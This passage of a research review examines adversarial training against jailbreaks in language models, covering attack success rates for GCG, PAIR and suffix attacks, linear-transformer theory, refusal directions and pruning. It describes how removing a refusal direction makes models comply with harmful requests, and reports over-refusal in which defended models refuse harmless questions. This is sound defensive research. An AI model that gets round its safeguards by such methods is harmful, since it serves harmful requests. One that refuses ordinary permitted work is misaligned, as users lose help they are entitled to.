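Standard benchmarks can miss over-refusal. Researchers usually run multiple-choice tests such as MMLU without the formatting used for conversations, so a model can keep its score and still refuse the same questions from a user. Xhonneux and colleagues found that, with conversation formatting, Zephyr refused none of 5,700 MMLU questions before CAT and 217 afterwards, while R2D2 refused 308.

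The results also depend on which harmless requests are used. In the tests by Sheshadri and colleagues, Llama-3 still answered 99.8% of harmless requests after latent adversarial training. When Dékány and colleagues tested a publicly released version of Llama-3 trained with this method, it answered 63.6% of the XSTest requests, compared with 98% for the original model. Scores from different papers are hard to compare even on XSTest, since Hu and colleagues report only 66% for the original Llama-3.

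Some of the harm goes beyond refusal. On MT-Bench, which grades the quality of conversations, MixAT reduced Llama-3's score from 73 to 56 out of 100 and the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's from 85 to 62. Their MMLU scores fell by only about 2 points, so the models kept most of their knowledge but gave worse answers in conversation. Over-refusal may contribute to the lower MT-Bench scores, but the scores alone don't show how much.

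### Stronger attacks and noisy measurements

Independent tests have not always confirmed the benefit of CAT. Wang and colleagues attacked a 13-billion-parameter version of Vicuna using methods that adapt to the defended model. CAT barely affected the two attacks that generate suffixes, which succeeded 98% to 100% of the time, and gave no protection against PAIR. They counted any reply without a standard refusal phrase as a successful attack, even if the reply was harmless or useless. But they used the same measure for the undefended model, so the lack of improvement is still notable.

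The choice of grader can change the results. Sheshadri and colleagues estimated GCG's success rate against the original Llama-3 at 19.7% with one automatic grader and 59.6% with another, though the ranking of training methods stayed broadly the same. Results for the same model can also differ between research groups. PAIR succeeded against R2D2 at least 40% of the time in tests by Xhonneux and colleagues, but only 7.5% in tests by Dékány and colleagues.

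An attacker is also more likely to succeed with repeated tries. When Dékány and colleagues sampled ten replies to each prompt, making the model's word choice more random hardly changed the average rate of harmful replies, but it raised the chance that at least one of the ten was harmful. Embedding attacks with no limit on the size of the perturbation broke every model that Xhonneux and colleagues had trained. These models are robust only to limited attacks, and the published success rates depend on the limits the testers chose.

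### Adversarial fine-tuning in deployed models

Most published experiments use open models with between 2 and 32 billion parameters. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* is a rare description of adversarial fine-tuning in a widely used product, Google's Gemini 2.5. Google used an automated system to search for strong attacks, then inserted them into conversations where the model was using tools.

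Google kept the example replies as close as possible to the model's normal output, to avoid lowering its general quality. Google combined supervised training on these replies with reinforcement learning, which rewards good behaviour and needs no example replies. It treats the trained model as one layer of protection alongside external defences. The attacks were text, so the method has no perturbation radius.

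## Theory of simplified transformers

Language models are too complicated for proofs like those for linear models, so theorists have studied a smaller transformer that solves linear regression problems. When the attacker perturbs this model's embeddings, adversarial training leads to a term much like the penalty in ridge regression. However, part of the resemblance comes from how the proof simplifies the loss. The model also solves only regression problems, so it never has to refuse a request.

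### Regression from examples in a prompt

In-context learning is a language model's ability to learn a task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. Theorists study it with numerical prompts, each containing $N$ inputs $x_i$ with their answers $y_i$, followed by a query $x_q$ whose answer is missing. All the answers in a prompt follow the same hidden rule, $y_i=w^\top x_i$, with a new random $w$ for each prompt. The model trains on many such prompts until it can estimate the missing answer from the examples.

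The model has a single layer of linear attention. Attention combines information from different positions in the prompt according to how well they match. Ordinary transformers first turn the match scores into positive numbers that add up to one, while linear attention uses the raw scores. From the starting weights that these proofs usually assume, the trained model's prediction simplifies to

$$\hat y=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N y_i\,x_i^\top A\,x_q ,$$

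where training determines the matrix $A$. Each example contributes its answer in proportion to how closely its input matches the query. The result is the same as fitting a linear regression to the examples with one step of gradient descent from zero, with $A$ controlling the step.

Suppose each input is a single number with mean zero and variance 1. In a long prompt, the average of $y_ix_i$ is close to $w$, so $A=1$ gives the right prediction, $wx_q$. In a shorter prompt, the average is noisy, and ordinary training on prompts with $N$ examples gives $A=N/(N+2)$, which is 0.95 when $N=40$. The model therefore shrinks its predictions slightly even without an attacker.

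### One altered example

*Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues, 2024) proves that an attacker who can replace a single example can make this model output any value. The prediction moves in proportion to each $y_i$, and the model cannot detect and discard outliers, so one sufficiently false answer outweighs all the true ones. In the case with 40 examples, if the altered example and the query both have an input of 1, raising one answer by 420 raises the prediction by 10.

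Shrinking $A$ doesn't solve this problem. Unless $A$ is zero, the attacker can simply make a larger change.

Anwar and colleagues also trained eight-layer transformers with the GPT-2 architecture on prompts of 40 examples with 20 features each. An attacker could bring the prediction close to a chosen target by altering the input of one example, but usually had to alter the answers of several. Adversarial training against three altered examples made the models much harder to steer with seven, especially when the attack changed the inputs. Ordinary training followed by 100,000 steps of adversarial fine-tuning worked about as well as 500,000 steps of adversarial training from scratch.

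Training against altered inputs barely reduced these models' accuracy on clean prompts. Merely shrinking predictions towards zero would have reduced it, so the models probably learned something else, such as giving less weight to outliers.

In the same experiments, attacks computed for the one-layer model increased the errors of the GPT-2-style models but didn't move their predictions to the attacker's target. Anwar and colleagues infer that the larger models do not solve the task with one step of gradient descent. If so, the one-layer theory describes the wrong algorithm even for small transformers trained on the same regression problems.

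### Short suffixes and long attacks

An attacker who can change examples without limit is a poor model of a jailbreak, which can use only tokens from a fixed vocabulary. *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* (Fu, Ding et al., 2025) therefore limits the size of each change. Fu, Ding and colleagues note that a token can be written as a vector with a 1 in that token's position and zeros elsewhere, so swapping one token for another always moves the vector by a distance of $\sqrt2$. In their regression problem, the attacker adds $M$ examples to the end of the prompt and moves each one's input by at most $\varepsilon$, which imitates a suffix of $M$ adversarial tokens.

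They train the model on an upper bound of the adversarial loss and obtain

$$A=\big(\Gamma\Lambda+\varepsilon^2\psi(M)\,I\big)^{-1}\Lambda,\qquad \psi(M)=\frac{M^2\,\mathrm{Tr}(\Lambda)}{(N+M)^2}.$$

Here $\Lambda$ is the covariance matrix of the inputs, $\mathrm{Tr}(\Lambda)$ is the sum of the features' variances, and $\Gamma$ is a matrix close to $\Lambda$ when the prompt is long. A larger radius or a longer training suffix makes $A$ smaller.

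Fu and colleagues prove that a bound on the error under attack depends on $\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}/M_{\text{train}}$, the ratio of the square root of the attack suffix's length to the length of the training suffix. Withstanding an attack four times as long should therefore take a training suffix only twice as long. When suffixes are short compared with the prompt, $\psi$ grows with the square of their length. Doubling the training suffix then quadruples the term $\varepsilon^2\psi$ and, once that term dominates, cuts $A$ to about a quarter. The squared error an attack adds is proportional to $A^2\psi(M_{\text{test}})$, so it falls to about a sixteenth. Quadrupling the attack's length multiplies this error by sixteen, which cancels the reduction. This reasoning works best for a model that has shrunk its predictions far below the right answers.

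To test the idea on language models, Fu and colleagues fine-tuned five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on GCG suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens, then attacked them with suffixes of 5 to 120 tokens. In all five, the correlation between GCG's success rate and the predicted ratio was above 0.7. For other suffix attacks, the correlation held only in some models, partly because training had already made some attacks fail almost every time. Training on 20-token suffixes reduced the success of attacks of up to 120 tokens by at least 30% in every test. It took about 12 to 14 hours, compared with 18 to 20 hours for 50-token suffixes.

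These experiments support training on short suffixes as a practical choice, but they don't establish the square-root relationship, because attack success would also correlate with other quantities that rise with the attack suffix's length and fall with the training suffix's length. The theory doesn't cover attacks without suffixes, and results for those varied. PAIR, for example, succeeded against Vicuna 84% of the time before adversarial training, 42% after training on 20-token suffixes and 55% after training on 50-token ones.

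### A ridge-like term

Fu and Wang bring the model closer to continuous adversarial training by adding an embedding matrix $W$, which turns each input $x_i$ into an embedding $Wx_i$. The attacker moves the embedding of every example by up to $\varepsilon$ but can't change the answers or the query. The exact worst case is hard to work with, so they too minimise an upper bound. Two of its four terms stay at zero during training, which leaves

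$$2\,\mathbb{E}\big(\hat y-y_q\big)^2+2\varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Tr}(\Lambda)\;\mathbb{E}\|BWx_q\|_2^2 ,$$

where $y_q$ is the right answer to the query and $B$ stands for the combined attention weights. The first term is the ordinary squared error, and the second is a penalty on the weights. For a given embedding matrix, the minimum is at

$$A=W^\top\big(W\Gamma\Lambda W^\top+\mathrm{Tr}(\Lambda)\,\varepsilon^2 I\big)^{-1}W\Lambda .$$

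The ridge regression solution is $(X^\top X/n+\lambda I)^{-1}X^\top y/n$. The transformer has $\mathrm{Tr}(\Lambda)\varepsilon^2I$ in place of $\lambda I$, so the squared radius $\varepsilon^2$ acts as the ridge penalty.

This is the closest known link between the linear result and the adversarial training of language models. In this model, ordinary training with the right penalty gives the same solution as training on the upper bound, as the norm-shrinkage explanation predicts.

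The formula determines only $A$, the combined effect of the embeddings and the attention weights. Large embeddings with small attention weights can produce the same $A$ as small embeddings with large attention weights. The theorem therefore shows that the model becomes less sensitive to its examples, but not that any particular weight matrix shrinks.

### How the upper bound produces the ridge penalty

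The upper bound relies on inequalities such as $(a+b)^2\le2a^2+2b^2$, which remove cross terms like $2ab$. In a plain linear model, a cross term of this kind separates adversarial training from ridge regression.

The case with one feature shows how much this matters. Let the inputs have variance 1, the prompt be very long and the embedding matrix be the number 1. The average size of an answer is then about $0.8|w|$, so the attacker can move the average of $y_ix_i$ by up to $0.8\varepsilon|w|$ from its true value of $w$. As a fraction of the right answer, the largest error is

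$$|1-A|+0.8\,\varepsilon|A| .$$

This is the expression from the regression with a single training example, with $0.8\varepsilon$ in place of $\delta$. The best $A$ is 1 when the radius is below about 1.25 and 0 when it is larger.

| Radius $\varepsilon$ | $A$ from the upper bound | $A$ from the exact loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 0.31 | 0 |

At a radius of 1, training on the upper bound halves the model's predictions, while exact adversarial training leaves them unchanged. With many features, exact training can also shrink predictions gradually over part of the range of radii. But the smooth, ridge-like shrinkage in the theorem comes from training on the upper bound, and exact training need not produce it.

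### An exact ridge term for classification

A ridge term can also arise without a loose bound. *Adversarially Pretrained Transformers May Be Universally Robust In-Context Learners* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2025) studies one-layer linear transformers trained adversarially on many classification tasks. These models can classify robustly in a new task after seeing only clean examples, because they focus on that task's robust features. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) extends the theory to several layers and proves how robust the models can become. The examples in the prompt are again clean, and an $\ell_2$ attacker changes only the query.

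For the Gaussian data in this theory, the most robust classifier possible is linear, with weights

$$(\Sigma+\tau I)^{-1}\mu .$$

Here $\mu$ holds the average strength of each feature, $\Sigma$ is the features' covariance matrix, and $\tau$ is zero without an attacker and grows with the radius. Kumano proves that a sufficiently deep linear transformer trained adversarially approaches this classifier's error under attack as the numbers of training tasks and examples increase. A transformer trained in the ordinary way generally has a higher error under attack, even with unlimited data.

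If the features are uncorrelated and have equal variances, however, adding $\tau$ multiplies every weight by the same number. This leaves the classifier's decisions unchanged, so ordinary training is already as robust as possible. With unequal variances, the penalty changes the direction of the weights. For example, if one feature has an average strength of 1 and a variance of 1, and another has a strength of 0.1 and a variance of 0.01, the best weights without an attacker are 1 and 10. At a radius of about 0.51, $\tau$ is 1 and the weights become 0.5 and 0.1, so the weak feature's weight falls from ten times the strong one's to a fifth of it.

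Kumano also trained six-layer transformers with ordinary attention on image classification and tested them on classes they hadn't seen. On Tiny ImageNet, adversarial training raised robust accuracy from 27.6% to 52.8% and lowered clean accuracy from 77.4% to 67.0%. On Caltech-256, robust accuracy rose from 23.8% to 62.4%, while clean accuracy fell from 78.0% to 74.6%. Robustness learned on some tasks can evidently carry over to others, but we can't tell from these tests whether a ridge-like penalty is the reason.

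This result is mathematically stronger than the one for embeddings, because its ridge term describes the best possible classifier exactly. But it is further from continuous adversarial training, because it involves no embeddings.

### Larger embeddings can cancel the attack

In the one-feature model, let the embedding weight be $s$ instead of 1. Fu and Wang's formula becomes

$$A=\frac{s^2}{s^2\Gamma+\varepsilon^2}=\frac{1}{\Gamma+(\varepsilon/s)^2} .$$

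Moving the embedding $sx_i$ by $\varepsilon$ has the same effect as moving the input $x_i$ by $\varepsilon/s$, so doubling the embedding weight $s$ halves the effective radius. This holds for both the exact loss and the upper bound, because the attention weights can shrink to keep the clean predictions the same.

Suppose the prompt is long, so that $\Gamma$ is about 1, and the radius is 1:

| Embedding weight $s$ | $A$ | Lowest value of the upper bound |
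|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.02 |

The model can bring the training loss arbitrarily close to the loss without an attacker by enlarging its embeddings. This growth undoes the robustness that the training was meant to provide, because the harm from an attacker who changes the original inputs is proportional to $A$, and $A$ returns to its ordinary value as the embeddings grow. Training with a fixed radius can therefore favor larger embedding weights, contrary to the prediction that adversarial training makes weights smaller.

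Fu and Wang's derivation doesn't capture this incentive, because it treats the part of the loss that depends only on the embedding matrix as a constant. Their formula gives the best attention weights for a fixed embedding matrix but doesn't determine the matrix that training will reach. In the one-feature case, no finite embedding weight is best, because a larger one always lowers the loss.

How much this matters in practice depends on whether developers train the embeddings, and for how long. They could remove the incentive by fixing the size of the embeddings or by increasing the radius in proportion to it.

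### The robustness bound

Fu and Wang's main theorem concerns an attacker who changes the inputs of the last $M$ examples by up to $\rho$ each. For the model trained on the upper bound, the expected error under this attack is at most

$$\mathcal O\!\left(\frac{(1+M\rho^2/N^2)\sum_i\sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\varepsilon^4}\right)+\mathcal O(1).$$

The $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how much it stretches inputs in different directions, and $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest. The bound falls as the training radius $\varepsilon$ rises. Fu and Wang think this explains why perturbing embeddings protects a model against text-based attacks.

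The bound is too loose to establish that. According to the proof, the constant at the end of the bound is $\mathrm{Tr}(\Lambda)$. A model that answers zero to every query has an expected error of half that amount under any attack, because the loss is half the squared error. The guarantee is therefore at least twice the error of a useless model. In the earlier theorem on suffix lengths, the guarantee is at least four times that error.

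The bound also keeps improving as the training radius grows without limit, while the model approaches one that always predicts zero. The proof drops a negative term that measures how well the predictions track the right answers, so the bound doesn't account for the accuracy lost when the radius is large.

The theorem's setting also differs from language models in several other ways. The theorem requires certain blocks of weights to start at zero and the embeddings to have no more dimensions than the inputs. The attacker changes the examples around a clean query, whereas continuous adversarial training perturbs the harmful request itself. The biggest difference is that the small model predicts a number and has no safe reply to learn, so the theory can't account for the gains from refusal training alone.

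### Evening out the embedding matrix

The first fraction in the bound is large when some singular values are large and the smallest is close to zero. Fu and Wang therefore add a regulariser to continuous adversarial training:

$$\beta\sum_i(\sigma_i-\bar\sigma)^2 ,$$

where $\bar\sigma$ is the average singular value and $\beta$ sets the strength. The regulariser pulls large and small singular values towards the average. They call the method embedding-regularised continuous adversarial training, or ER-CAT.

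They tested it on six models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, using 100 harmful requests. Four of the six attacks search for suffixes: GCG, BEAST, GCQ and one of the methods named AutoDAN. The other two are PAIR and DeepInception, a human-written role-play prompt. Each jailbreak prompt had five tries. They measured usefulness by having a judge model compare the tested models' answers to ordinary requests with those of an older model, Davinci003. The table gives the average success rate over the six attacks and the share of comparisons won, adjusted for answer length.

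| Model | Attack success: original | Continuous | Regularised | Win rate: original | Continuous | Regularised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 60.1% | 7.6% | 10.9% | 76.9% | 36.7% | 65.1% |
| Mistral | 59.8% | 4.9% | 5.8% | 91.0% | 15.8% | 29.1% |
| Llama-2 | 21.2% | 12.4% | 5.7% | 86.7% | 67.5% | 65.8% |
| Llama-3.1 | 20.5% | 2.1% | 2.5% | 86.0% | 45.7% | 29.7% |
| Qwen2.5 | 53.8% | 12.5% | 9.0% | 91.1% | 77.1% | 74.1% |
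| Gemma | 21.7% | 6.1% | 6.3% | 64.0% | 41.8% | 40.4% |

Both methods reduced attack success in every model, but the regulariser had mixed effects. Llama-2 and Qwen2.5 became more robust but slightly less useful. Vicuna and Mistral kept much more of their usefulness but were somewhat easier to attack, and PAIR's success rate against Vicuna rose from 7.8% to 16%. Gemma hardly changed. Llama-3.1 lost another 16 points of win rate without becoming more robust on average.

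Along with the regulariser, Fu and Wang also changed the weight of the adversarial part of the loss, from 0.5 in the continuous version to 0.1 in the regularised one. The lower weight puts more emphasis on ordinary replies, which could by itself explain why Vicuna and Mistral became more useful and less robust. They report no run that used the 0.1 weight without the regulariser. Win rates were sensitive to such settings. Vicuna's rose from 23.6% to 36.7% when Fu and Wang relaxed the cut-offs on the loss in continuous training.

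Fu and Wang varied the regulariser's strength, $\beta$, between 0.2 and 1 and found no steady trend, though one might expect its strength to matter if the regulariser were responsible for the gains. On Qwen2.5, GCG's success rate stayed between 14% and 19%. On Vicuna, it was between 12% and 17% at five of the six settings and 30% at the other. Even at the lowest setting, Vicuna's win rate was 59%, compared with 36.7% from continuous training. Fu and Wang suspect that their optimiser, AdamW, compensates for changes in $\beta$ by rescaling the gradients. But AdamW cancels changes only in the gradient's overall size, not in the size of one term relative to the others, so this explanation works only for weights whose gradient comes mainly from the regulariser.

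Varying the radius gave somewhat better support. As Fu and Wang raised it from 0 to 0.1, Vicuna's usefulness fell quickly under continuous training but held up better with the regulariser, while robustness was similar. On Qwen2.5, the regularised version was more robust in most cases once the radius exceeded 0.02. These runs don't resolve the question of the loss weight.

Fu and Wang also tracked the singular values during training. Compared with continuous training, the regulariser lowered the largest value, raised the smallest and reduced the spread, though they note that the reduction may have been too small. The average changed by less than 2% in every model, even though halving all the singular values would have cut the regulariser by three quarters. Evening out the values around a constant average does lower their sum of squares somewhat, as a by-product of changing the matrix's shape.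 The experiment doesn't test whether shrinking the whole embedding matrix would make a language model more robust.

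## Measurements inside fine-tuned language models

No published study seems to compare a language model's weight norms, Jacobian norms or local Lipschitz constants before and after adversarial fine-tuning. The closest is Fu and Wang's record of the embedding matrix's singular values, which covers one matrix out of hundreds. The other evidence is indirect, and some of it suggests that the total norm would be the wrong quantity to measure.

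### How little an adapter can shrink

A low-rank adapter turns the original matrix $W_0$ into $W_0+AB$, whose Frobenius norm satisfies

$$\|W_0+AB\|_F^2=\|W_0\|_F^2+2\langle W_0,AB\rangle+\|AB\|_F^2 ,$$

where $\langle W_0,AB\rangle$ is the sum of the products of matching entries. Suppose $W_0$ has norm 100 and the update has norm 2. If the update is unrelated to $W_0$, the middle term is close to zero and the norm rises to 100.02. For the norm to fall to 98, the update would have to be an exact negative multiple of $W_0$, which is impossible for a low-rank update if $W_0$ has full rank.

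For the same reason, an adapter can't shrink a matrix evenly. Halving every weight takes an update of $-W_0/2$, which has the same rank as $W_0$. With an adapter of rank 16, the 100th-largest singular value of the new matrix must lie between the 84th and 116th singular values of the original.

The rescaling experiment in *MixAT* comes closest to a test of weight size. Attack success fell as Dékány and colleagues scaled up $AB$, and factors between 0.5 and 1 already gave MixAT good robustness with little loss of usefulness. Norm shrinkage could explain this only if the middle term were negative and larger in magnitude than the last one. Anyone could compute both terms from the released models.

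Ordinary fine-tuning gives no reason to expect shrinkage either. *Weight Spectra Induced Efficient Model Adaptation* (2025) compares the weights of LLaMA3-8B before and after fine-tuning on commonsense questions. The largest singular values grew and the rest hardly changed, which would raise the norm slightly. The training involved no attacker, so the result is only a guide to what ordinary fine-tuning does.

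The rank of the weight change is no easier to interpret. For an adapter, the developer sets the maximum rank in advance. For other kinds of fine-tuning, *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) counts the singular values above 1% of the largest one. By this count, an update from supervised fine-tuning reached 97% of full rank, but the difference between two random initialisations of the same model reached 99.6%.

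The direction of a weight change may be more informative than its size. *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance* (2026) finds that the training objective accounts for the main geometric difference between adapters' weight changes. *LoX* (2025) starts from the hypothesis that ordinary safety training works through the few strongest directions of the weight change, and that later fine-tuning makes a model less safe by counteracting them. Neither concerns adversarial training, but a similar analysis of adversarially trained adapters would be straightforward.

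### Why normalisation layers hide the scale

Even a large fall in the norm might have no effect on a model's answers. Transformers contain normalisation layers, which rescale the vectors passing through the network. The two common kinds are LayerNorm and RMSNorm, and both act on each token's vector separately, as *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* (2026) sets out. For a vector $z$ with $d$ entries, RMSNorm computes

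$$n(z)=\sqrt d\,\frac{z}{\|z\|_2},$$

apart from a learned scale for each entry and a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Halving $z$ leaves $n(z)$ unchanged.

In models built like Llama, each layer reads a normalised copy of a running vector, called the residual stream, and adds its output to that vector. Halving the token embeddings and every matrix that writes to the stream halves the whole stream. The normalisation layers undo this change, so the model responds to every prompt exactly as before, and every text jailbreak works just as well.

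Shrinking the embeddings makes the model more sensitive to a continuous attack of fixed radius, so an attacker who perturbs embeddings does better against the shrunken model. Suppose an embedding is $(3,4)$ and the attacker adds $(-0.4,0.3)$, a change of length 0.5. This moves the normalised vector by 0.14. If we halve the embedding to $(1.5,2)$, the same change moves it by 0.28. Conversely, enlarging the embeddings made the simplified transformer less sensitive.

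Normalisation doesn't cancel every change of scale. The query and key matrices determine how strongly tokens attend to one another, and halving both divides the attention scores by four, unless the model normalises queries and keys as well. Halving the final output matrix makes sampling more random but leaves the most likely next token the same. A norm for the whole model combines all these changes into one number.

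### Measuring sensitivity directly

A better measurement would be how much the outputs change when the inputs do. The global Lipschitz constant is a poor choice for this. *Scaling Makes It Possible* (2026) describes exact constants for full language models as requiring too much computation and uses an upper bound built from the layers' spectral norms.

Such bounds can be extremely loose. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025) describes transformers trained without layer normalisation and with limits on the norms of the weight matrices throughout training. A model with 145 million parameters and a Lipschitz bound below 10 correctly predicted 21.2% of the next tokens in internet text, compared with 39.4% for an unconstrained baseline. To match the baseline, the researchers had to relax the limits until the bound reached $10^{264}$. Yet the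 largest activation in that model on a batch of 393,000 tokens was only 160, compared with 148,480 in the baseline, so the model evidently operates far from its worst case.

They also tested robustness, but on small image classifiers. They compared two networks that each classified about 45% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, one with a Lipschitz bound of 15.2 and the other with a bound of about 7,600. Under $\ell_2$ attacks, the more tightly bounded network lost less accuracy as the attack radius grew, even without adversarial training. This supports the prediction that shrinking weights by means other than adversarial training gives robustness, though the two networks also used different optimisers, and 45% is a low accuracy for CIFAR-10. A similar test for jailbreaks would need a norm-constrained language model that can hold a conversation and has learned to refuse.

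Local sensitivity takes much less compute to measure. For a harmful request, a single backward pass gives the gradient of the margin $m(x)$, the log-odds of the safe reply over the harmful one, with respect to every token's embedding. Measuring the margin and its gradients before and after adversarial fine-tuning would distinguish a stronger preference for refusing from lower sensitivity. The same measurements on a copy fine-tuned without the attacker would show how much of each effect comes from the perturbations.

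Gradients measured on one kind of prompt can mislead about a model's robustness to another. Asante, Chowdhury and Li (2025), in *Decomposed Trust*, scored each layer of several LLaMA-2 models by multiplying its activations by the gradient of the loss. They measured how much the score changed when an attacker altered the input of a text-classification task. Fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter base model on mathematics cut the average change in the embedding layer, over three tasks, from 0.19 to 0.04. But the fine-tuned model was much easier to manipulate with jailbreak instructions, and the share of immoral actions it labelled "not wrong" rose from 10% to 92%.

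Another possible measure is the number of internal features that a prompt activates. In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) counted these with sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into separate features. A small model trained on typo-free stories used nearly 30% more features when every word contained a typo. In Llama 3.1 8B, the number of active features also rose with typos, and accuracy on a knowledge test fell from 67% to 51% when one word in 20 had a typo. They report that jailbreak prompts activate extra features too. Extra features are only correlated with worse performance, but counting them before and after adversarial fine-tuning could show whether the model's internal response to jailbreaks has become more stable.

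### The refusal direction

Researchers know more about how models represent refusal than about their sensitivity. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that refusal in a range of chat models depends mainly on a single direction in the residual stream. To find it, they subtracted the average activation on harmless instructions from the average on harmful ones. With $\hat r$ as the resulting direction, scaled to length 1, they removed it from every activation $x$ by computing

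$$x'=x-\hat r\,\hat r^\top x .$$

The models then complied with many harmful requests, and adding the direction made them refuse harmless ones. These are interventions, so they show that the direction helps cause refusal.

The same edit can be made in the weights by preventing the embeddings and every layer from writing along $\hat r$. The model loses much of its ability to refuse, but the total norm of its weights falls only very slightly, so the total norm is a poor measure of safety. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, removing one direction lowers a matrix's norm by about 0.01% if its squared norm is spread evenly across its outputs.

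Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, studied how adversarial training changes this direction. They compared the released Llama-2-7B chat model, which has had ordinary safety training, with two adversarially trained versions, one trained against perturbations of the embeddings and the other against perturbations of the residual stream at the fourth layer. For each model, they took the differences in activations between harmful and harmless instructions and measured how much of the variation lay along the main directions. They then removed each model's own refusal direction and tested the model on 520 harmful requests.

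| | Ordinary safety training | Embeddings perturbed | Fourth layer perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation along the main direction | 49% | 44% | 54% |
| Variation along the second direction | 5% | 5% | 20% |
| Refusals after removing the model's own direction | 20% | 38% | 17% |

Perturbing the fourth layer concentrated refusal in two directions, although Abbas and colleagues had expected it to spread refusal out. The refusal direction from this model was also the most effective one to remove from the other two models. Perturbing the embeddings, which is closer to continuous adversarial training, changed the structure little but almost doubled the share of requests the model still refused. The difference between 20% and 17% is less certain because the confidence intervals overlap.

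The refusal rates come from an intervention, so they show how much each model depends on the removed direction. They are weaker evidence about the effects of adversarial training, because the comparison covers only one base model and includes no model with the same extra fine-tuning but no perturbations. Abbas and colleagues also didn't test jailbreak prompts, so we can't tell whether a model that depends less on one direction is harder to jailbreak. The shares of variation can't be used to detect norm shrinkage, because halving every activation would leave them unchanged.

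*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies distinct directions for different kinds of refusal, rather than the single direction described in earlier work. Steering a model along each direction produced the same refusal rate but a different style of refusal.

*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) tries to make refusal depend on several directions, so that a jailbreak can't disable it by suppressing just one. Removing and adding directions in the trained Llama3-8B showed that more than one of them helps cause refusal. Jailbreak prompts also failed to suppress all the directions at once. This second finding comes from comparing activations across prompts, so it is consistent with the intended mechanism but doesn't prove that the remaining directions stopped the attacks.

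Removing the refusal direction can also serve as the attack in adversarial training. *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (2024) removes it from the activations while the model learns to refuse, and recomputes it every four training steps. This attack has no perturbation radius, because the size of the change depends on how much of the direction each activation contains. To withstand it, a model has to learn another way to refuse, which shrinking the weights wouldn't provide.

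### Pruning

Pruning sets some of a model's weights to zero, usually to reduce the computing resources needed to run it. In *Pruning for Protection*, Hasan, Rugina and Wang (2024) tested whether it also makes models harder to jailbreak. They scored each weight in the attention layers by its size times the typical size of its input, then set the lowest-scoring weights to zero, with no further training. Their test combined 225 harmful tasks with ten jailbreak templates.

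Deleting 20% of these weights in LLaMA-2 Chat raised its refusal rate by an average of 8.5% and hardly changed its scores on standard benchmarks. With 30% deleted, the model refused less often than the original. Vicuna improved moderately, and Mistral didn't improve. Hasan and colleagues observe that the benefit was largest in the model that was initially safest, which suggests that pruning can strengthen refusal training but can't replace it.

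Their results on other attacks are weak. They ran GCG on ten requests per model. It succeeded four times against the original LLaMA-2, and five, four, zero and four times against the models pruned by 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. They report the drop to zero as statistically significant, with a p-value of 0.03, but Fisher's exact test, which suits such small samples, gives about 0.09. The success rate also returned to its original level at 40% pruning. When they put requests from another data set into the same templates, the original model already refused 5,699 out of 5,720, and the best pruned model refused seven more.

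Hasan and colleagues attribute the improvement to a regularising effect. To support this, they pruned 30% of the weights in ordinary linear regressions with correlated features. The error on new data usually fell, but by no more than about 2%, and it rose in one of the 12 settings. The regressions included no adversarial attacks, so the results concern generalisation rather than robustness.

Pruning is a poor test of norm shrinkage because it removes the weights that contribute least to the norm. If the weights follow a bell curve and their inputs are equally large, deleting the smallest 20% lowers the $\ell_2$ norm by only about 0.2% and the $\ell_1$ norm by about 3%. Pruning all the layers of LLaMA-2 also gave less protection than pruning the attention layers alone, although it removed more weights.

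Measurements inside the pruned model suggest that it may have become better at distinguishing jailbreak templates from normal language, rather than less sensitive in general. Its attention was more sharply focused, and the tokens of the harmful request attended more to each other and less to the surrounding template. The pruned model also assigned lower probability to jailbreak templates than the original did, while its predictions on ordinary text were only slightly worse.

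### Low-rank compression

Low-rank compression simplifies a weight matrix by keeping only its largest singular values. Asante and colleagues applied three versions of it to the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 base model, which was not trained to refuse, and one version to Qwen-2.5. They tested the compressed models on text classification with altered inputs rather than on jailbreaks. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the models lost under attack and what share of the total singular values each compressed model kept. FWSVD is a version that gives more weight to important parameters.

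| Model | Sentiment | Duplicate questions | Logical inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2, original | 18.8 | 37.5 | 6.8 |
| LLaMA-2, plain compression, 50% kept | 19.6 | 9.9 | −3.2 |
| LLaMA-2, plain compression, 30% kept | −3.5 | 1.6 | 13.4 |
| LLaMA-2, FWSVD, 50% kept | 30.2 | 13.6 | 22.9 |
| Qwen-2.5, original | 21.9 | 63.4 | 23.7 |
| Qwen-2.5, plain compression, 50% kept | near 0 | near 0 | 2.3 |

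Asante and colleagues conclude that compression generally improves robustness. The figures don't establish this, because a model that guesses at random also loses no accuracy under attack. The negative numbers mean that the model did better on attacked inputs than on clean ones, which can happen when a model is close to guessing. Other evidence suggests that compression damaged the models. When LLaMA-2 had to judge whether actions were wrong, plain compression to 50% reduced its accuracy from 53% to 13% without examples in the prompt, but only from 63% to 57% with them.

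They attribute the robustness results to the condition number, the ratio of a matrix's largest singular value to its smallest, rather than to smaller norms. If a matrix has singular values of 10, 5 and 1, dropping the last one reduces the ratio between the largest and smallest remaining values from 10 to 2. The spectral norm stays at 10, and the Frobenius norm falls by less than half a percent. Low-rank compression therefore doesn't change the spectral norm, which limits how much a layer can amplify a perturbation.

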